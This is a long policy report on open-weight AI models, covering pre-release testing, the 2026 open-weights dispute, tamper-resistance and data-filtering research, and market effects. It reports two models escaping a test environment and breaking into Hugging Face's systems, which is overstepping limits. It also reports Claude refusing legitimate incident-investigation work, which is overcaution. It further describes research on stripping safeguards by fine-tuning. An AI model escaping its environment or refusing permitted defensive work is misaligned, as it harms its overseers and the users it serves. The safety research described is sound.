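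The biology results could support release under a marginal-risk rule but block it under a fixed capability limit. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss added little marginal risk on this measure. But the best models in the comparison, some of them open, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A fixed limit set slightly below expert level might have ruled out all of these releases.

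Thinking Machines applied a marginal test to its Inkling models in July 2026, asking whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organisations tested the models for problems including help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts at sabotage. The company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more capable than other open models on its weapons and hacking tests. It published this reasoning but little about the models themselves. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, much shorter than is usual for an American laboratory.

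Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights is the best-known Chinese example. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August, because the model's ability to find and exploit flaws had grown faster than it expected. Selected security partners got access first. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

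Tse and colleagues present this as staged release in practice, though Z.ai employees helped write their framework. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues object that the final release lacked meaningful safeguards, but they accept that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The licence is unlikely to stop an attacker. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

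Government testing also came after release. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. It published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Such late assessments can warn defenders, but they cannot inform the decision to release the weights.

Other large developers of open models have a patchier record. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publish one. They also found that Mistral had published a guide to filtering users' inputs but no wider tests of dangerous capabilities. Both companies may have disclosed more since. Amazon's 2025 framework sets thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI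 research, and commits the company to suitable safeguards before it deploys a model that crosses them.

Because these policies are voluntary, companies can treat similar models very differently. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because the model might help people make weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability. The index did not measure whether models could help make weapons, so the score does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but no common test existed that could have determined whether it was.

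### The July 2026 dispute

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these technical questions into a public argument. The Chinese model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price, and Trump administration officials considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Mistral. Google and OpenAI signed a little late, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect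 its business.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied the following Monday that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The two sides agree on more than the accusations suggest. Both oppose banning open models as a category, and both believe that these models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, though Amodei adds "at least for some use cases". He also describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that altered versions are hard to trace.

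Amodei and the signatories disagree about mandatory testing. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be safety-tested before release, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. The signatories support rigorous evaluation but do not mention making it compulsory, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works much less well for open weights than for a product the maker can recall, because by the time somebody demonstrates a serious harm, many people will already have downloaded the model.

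Mandatory tests are imperfect proxies for what people can do in the real world, and a regulator would still have to choose between a marginal comparison and a fixed limit. Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

The other disagreement is about whether broad access favours defenders. The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent researchers will find and fix more problems than a few companies can. A case from the same month supports them. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to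 use Claude models to investigate. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then got help from a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and the main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face investigation does not resolve this concern, since repairing a computer system is far faster than vaccinating a population. It does show that restricting access is harmful when legitimate defenders cannot get help in time. Closed developers could reduce that harm by approving more security teams in advance for versions with fewer safeguards, but those teams would still depend on the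 developer's permission.

The signatories may not agree on where the danger begins. OpenAI signed the letter, and less than a month later its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the warning came on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

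## Can a model be kept safe once its weights are public?

Testing before release is especially important for open models because the developer can do little afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but every existing copy would keep working.

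A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up account bans and usage monitoring, and users can switch off any filter that comes with the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, so Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular model can persist in the many products that depend on it. Only the safety training in the weights remains, and people with access to the weights can remove that too.

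One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version for everyone else to use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models without their original safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Companies can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

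Users also get around the safeguards on closed models, but a provider that discovers a workaround can block it for all its customers at once.

### Training models to resist tampering

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes a model's behavior more than it changes the knowledge stored in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes evidence that safety training often leaves a model's abilities in place beneath a "wrapper". Researchers have tried to make this wrapper harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during training or by disrupting the internal activity that a harmful request sets off.

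*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such defences work. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models, most of them small, to nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with added defences. The researchers scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

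Casper and colleagues report that developers of new defences commonly claim a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that in other researchers' tests even the best defences last only several hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). One likely reason is that each defence trains the model against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders can try others.

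### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on risky biology. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 to 9 percent of the collection. A milder one used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

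The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Models could do well on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

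O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. This is still not a large amount of computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Filtering should therefore work best when the missing material is hard to find, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

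Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available proteins and some without the viral ones. They scored each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but only 0.071 with the filtered data, while scores for other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families were barely affected. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the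 largest model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a way to strengthen filtering by actively suppressing a subject during training, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in this one, so it may keep growing in larger models. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the model originally trained on. The suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

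Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when they could see the relevant abstract. An additional defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much worse a model that lacks the filtered knowledge but has a search tool would do at complex, realistic tasks.

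Deciding what to remove is also difficult. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They also question whether it can separate attacking computer systems from defending them, since both require much the same knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which removes less harmless text. They concede that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter correctly, but consider filtering the safer choice while defences added after training remain weak.

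### Storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts

If a developer filters sensitive material out of its training data, legitimate users lose that knowledge too, unless the developer pays to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, developed by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, that avoids this problem. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for instance, the virology modules always change, while the rest of the model changes only part of the time, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the modules. A developer could delete them before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved laboratories.

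The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Roland and colleagues express performance as a fraction of an ordinary model's training, so a score of 0.6 in virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through. By switching modules on and off, they got five versions of the model from one training run. These performed about as well as five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much training.

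GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels. The average score in the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. With filtering, the whole model learns from any unlabelled virology papers, but with GRAM much of what it learns from them still goes into the virology modules. This could be an advantage, because nobody can label the entire web accurately.

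The tampering test was much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker had about 0.5 million tokens of text per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Removal seemed to be more effective in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Roland and colleagues have also yet to work out how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot that follows instructions. In the Anthropic statement on open weights, Amodei mentions this research as a promising way to make open models safer, but Anthropic has not used the method in its own products and is unsure whether it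 ever will.

### How much misuse has there been?

The best-documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also cite language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

In biology, the best evidence comes from an experiment rather than from real attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory. They attempted tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, without instructions or help from other people. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models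 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, but that gap could be due to chance. The AI group also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

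The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists within two months. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit. It also did not study trained biologists, who may be a greater concern.

The trial also can't settle what newer models would do. The participants used the best closed models of their time, and the open models of late 2026 are probably stronger, since open models have usually trailed closed ones by less than a year. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in both biology and hacking. The models caused some of the obstacles in the trial by often recommending the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not give a beginner manual skill.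 Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two sources used different tests, so their estimates do not prove that the gap has widened again.

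In one test, AISI had GLM-5.2 attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so the result probably overstates what the model could do against a well-defended company. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

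Attackers are clearly interested in open models. The automated attack on Taiwan's government is one sign of this, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports another, quoting a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Forum talk is much weaker evidence than an attack, but misuse of open models is likely to be recorded less completely than misuse of closed ones. A closed provider can find abuse in its own logs, while the developer of an open model usually learns of it only if a victim or investigator identifies the model the attacker used.

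### What open weights give researchers and defenders

Many of the findings above depended on public weights. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for tampering because they could download and alter them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can compare models that differ mainly in whether their training data included the risky material.

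Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, also need access to the weights. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on such access, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. This work can lead to better safeguards. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the evidence that safety training suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them helped persuade researchers to try filtering the training data instead.

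It is less clear how much of this research needs the weights of the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both trained fairly small models of their own. But some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and results from a model with a few billion parameters may not carry over to one with trillions. A developer could give approved researchers access to larger models without publishing the weights, although it would then be choosing which critics could study them.

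Open models also have more immediate benefits for security teams, which can run them on their own machines without sending details of an attack to another company. No provider can refuse the work, whereas Hugging Face met a refusal when it tried to use Claude to investigate its break-in. Graphistry, a company that makes tools for security investigations, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work of nearly frontier quality. Open models are also cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

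### Why software and biology may differ

Software makers can often fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, more than people had reported from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in the browser's next version, according to Anthropic. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Mozilla learned of these flaws months before an open model had similar skills.

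A repair protects users only once they install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it, to protect users who are slow to update. But Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can study a repair before most users have it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers will probably have to deliver updates much faster, and owners of equipment that rarely gets updates will be worse off than browser users.

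Unlike a software update, defences against a new virus can take years to develop, as Amodei warned. A six-month head start would therefore achieve little unless governments had already prepared protective equipment and ways to detect an outbreak.

However, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as software, and most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed even with a laboratory provided. These requirements give society chances to intervene before any harm occurs. For example, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order. Such checks work whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

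The case for filtering the most dangerous knowledge out of open models looks stronger in biology than in software. Most people who use a general-purpose model don't need advanced virology, so a developer could leave it out of the public version without affecting them much. Leaving out hacking skills would also make the model less useful to security teams, and would probably make it worse at ordinary programming. Even in biology, though, current filters would only slow down a capable attacker.

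## Have open weights reduced the power of the largest companies?

Given these risks, the case for publishing weights depends heavily on the benefits. Advocates expect open models to limit what the largest companies can charge, because customers will not pay much more for a closed model than it costs to run an open one that does the job about as well. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, a newsletter about the AI business, argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Advocates also expect open models to let customers leave a provider whose terms they dislike, and to let new companies build products without paying to train a model. All of these effects depend on how good the open models are.

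### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, then counted the days between the two releases.

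On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag measured this way grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

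Epoch AI's index of general capability showed open models lagging closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025. The average gap in scores was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. It is six to seven months in hacking, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

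Other tests give quite different results. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while three other leading closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that the earlier Kimi K3 came tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked first in a website-building contest but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional work graded by experts. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time.

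Models improve so quickly that a lag of a few months can determine whether a model can do a job. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they could complete. The length closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Mozilla concluded that both kinds of model could do jobs of under eight hours and neither could do jobs of more than twelve, so the lag mattered only for jobs in between. But customers may pay a great deal for work in that range, and the range shifts to longer jobs with each new generation of models.

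These lags also count only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected organisations. For prices, the relevant comparison is between models that customers can buy. But a company's power also depends on the models it keeps for itself, which it can use in its own research, and open models are further behind those than the published figures indicate.

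### Customers moved more work than money

Use of open models has grown quickly. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined which models developers choose, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes their requests to hundreds of models. According to MIT Sloan's summary, closed models processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens, even though open models offered about 90 percent of the performance and cost 87 percent less to run. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla. However, the paper's data covered just under 1 percent of the market, and developers who use a service built for switching between models are probably unusually willing to switch.

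Data from larger businesses show the same trend. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November, based on figures from the software company Databricks. The figures cover more than 10,000 organisations that send their AI requests through a Databricks product, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). A September survey of about 400 American business leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found a smaller rise, from 11 percent of use a year earlier to 19 percent (*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*).

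Over the same year, open models' share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent, according to 岳's (2026) summary of the Menlo study in the Chinese business press, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*. Low prices explain this. A million tokens cost an average of $0.13 from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. If open models process 19 of every 100 tokens at those prices, they account for about 4 percent of spending.

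Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, meanwhile increased their share of what businesses spent on using AI from 50 percent to 69 percent in a year. Patience reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second, and that it made a small profit on an adjusted basis. Open models did not stop this growth, though they may have slowed it.

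Two customers have cut their spending by moving work to open-weight models. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was paying more each month for Anthropic's Claude than for its staff. In June 2026 it made DeepSeek-V4 its default model and cut the cost of inference by about 95 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half, even though use kept growing. It moved routine work, such as reviewing code and summarising documents.

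*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that open models did a large volume of low-cost work, while customers kept paying for closed models when a task mattered more. Even very large price differences did not shift all demand to open models.

### Have open models lowered closed prices?

The evidence that open models limit what companies can charge for closed ones is indirect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where use shifted between open and closed models as their relative prices and abilities changed. This suggests that the two kinds of model compete for the same customers. It does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have charged without open models, and the two companies would still have competed with each other.

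Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model of roughly GPT-4's ability fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Open models probably contributed to this, but so did better chips, more efficient software and competition among closed providers.

Open models seem to put a fairly loose cap on prices at the frontier. Moonshot launched its open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to Willison, this was the same price as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could still charge this premium for a closed model that scored three points higher.

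Open models do not always stay cheap. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla records as the first rise in list prices for an open model. But DeepSeek cannot stop other companies from hosting weights it has already published, so its customers could switch to another host without having to change models, as they would if a closed provider raised its price.

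There is better evidence that open weights help newcomers. The coding tool Cursor, for example, uses its Kimi-based model to compete with products from Anthropic and OpenAI. But most companies do not yet alter the models they use. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo study, only 10 percent of AI developers gave models further training in 2026, up from 6 percent in 2025. Of those that did, 91 percent relied on an outside partner.

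### What free weights cost to run

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, can be expensive to run even if it is free to download. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips. The actual Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes and needs 20. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and these chips commonly come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers with 24 chips.

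Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $40,000 at its release in 2022, according to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. At that price, 24 chips cost $960,000 before electricity, networking and staff. Renting them at $2 an hour each, roughly the 2024 rate, costs $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year. Current prices will differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion that hosted access is far cheaper for small users.

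A company that sends three input tokens for every output token would pay an average of $4 per million tokens at Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Tokens per day | Hosted access | Renting 24 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $80 | $1,152 |
| 100 million | $400 | $1,152 |
| 288 million | $1,152 | $1,152 |

The company breaks even at 288 million tokens a day, if the chips can process that many. It would have to keep them busy day and night, which is much easier for a host with thousands of customers. A hospital or law firm might still pay extra to keep its data on its own machines. Most other users will rent access to an open model, as they do with a closed one, but they can choose among several hosts.

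Smaller models are much cheaper to run but less capable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model for a single server was 10 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points behind.

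Hardware is also developers' most common complaint about open models. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27 percent named infrastructure or computing costs as a problem, 23 percent named the difficulty of deployment, and only 17 percent thought the models performed too poorly. The share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower with open models than with closed ones.

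### Does openness help the companies it is supposed to weaken?

If most people run open models on rented chips, the owners of those chips get paid whichever model people use. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this criticism in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that openness can make AI more transparent and let people reuse and adapt models. But they argue that it cannot spread power by itself, because few organisations have the compute, data and labour needed to build and deploy large systems.

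They also argue that openness can benefit the companies that practise it. Outsiders who build with a company's tools, such as PyTorch, the programming framework Meta created, improve those tools and produce work that the company can easily absorb. Companies have also appealed to openness when lobbying against regulation.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman argue from competition law that open-source development is an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. A cloud company could favour its own model over an independent open one that it also hosts, or make customers buy its model and cloud services together. They add that dominant platforms have used open-source systems to entrench themselves before.

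The motives of today's developers partly support this argument. RedMonk describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model". Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models partly to sell more hardware, and Alibaba and Google develop models partly to attract customers to their clouds. In late 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of open models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon released Ergo's weights a year later. Amazon can profit from a free model if customers rent its machines to run it, which a small laboratory without a cloud business cannot do.

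The five largest hyperscalers also increased their share of the world's AI compute while open models were improving. Open models did not prevent this increase, though they may not have caused it.

One reply is that the critics look for power in the wrong place. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, draw on download records from Hugging Face, where Kaffee works. In the early 2020s, American companies' models made up well over half of open-weight downloads. Hobbyists, small collectives and Chinese companies have since taken much of that share. Many of the newcomers compress and repackage models to run on ordinary hardware, and a single repackaged version can affect adoption as much as a major new model.

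This is good evidence that more people influence which models developers use and how they adapt them. It is weaker evidence about economic power, since free downloads bring a model's maker no revenue. Kaffee and Longpre also report that fewer than 40 percent of the models people downloaded in 2025 came with meaningful information about their training data, down from a majority in 2022.

Another reply is that competition at one layer is worth having even if the layers below stay concentrated. At least six companies offered Muse Spark Open when Meta released it, and the model runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. A customer can therefore switch hosts, and to some extent chip designers, without giving up the model. The critics are still right that chip manufacturing is concentrated, because TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Cheap open models may even increase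 TSMC's sales by encouraging people to use more AI. Open weights seem to have moved some bargaining power from model developers to customers and hosts, but very little away from the owners and makers of chips.

### What happens when the developer changes its mind

Customers who can leave a closed provider still depend on somebody to publish the next open model, and Meta's example shows how uncertain that is. Its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models for three years, but it never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest planned Llama 4 model. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which it described as "not suitable for open sourcing", according to RedMonk. Anyone could keep running Llama, but Meta offered no large open successor for six months.

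On 15 October Meta partly reversed course and published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training first. The new licence limits commercial use, though Meta says many developers can use the model for free. Three days before the release, Meta had launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Patience observes that Meta now sells one model and gives the other away, and that the free one will be good enough for many potential buyers of the paid one. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to keep its open models less capable than its closed ones.

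Chinese developers filled much of the gap. In the Menlo study, their models received 89 percent of American businesses' spending on open models, compared with 7 percent for Llama. 岳 reports that Kimi alone received 61 percent. Spending on open models is therefore at least as concentrated as spending on closed ones, where Anthropic had 55 percent of API spending. The comparison slightly exaggerates the power of Moonshot, Kimi's developer, because other companies can host Kimi and collect some of that money. But only Moonshot can decide whether the next Kimi will be open, and it has already tightened its licence once.

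Governments add to the uncertainty. According to RedMonk, China supports its open developers through means such as an $8 billion national AI investment fund. It could change the terms of that support. The American government has considered restricting the use of Chinese models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and few of their developers have an obvious way to pay for ever larger training runs.

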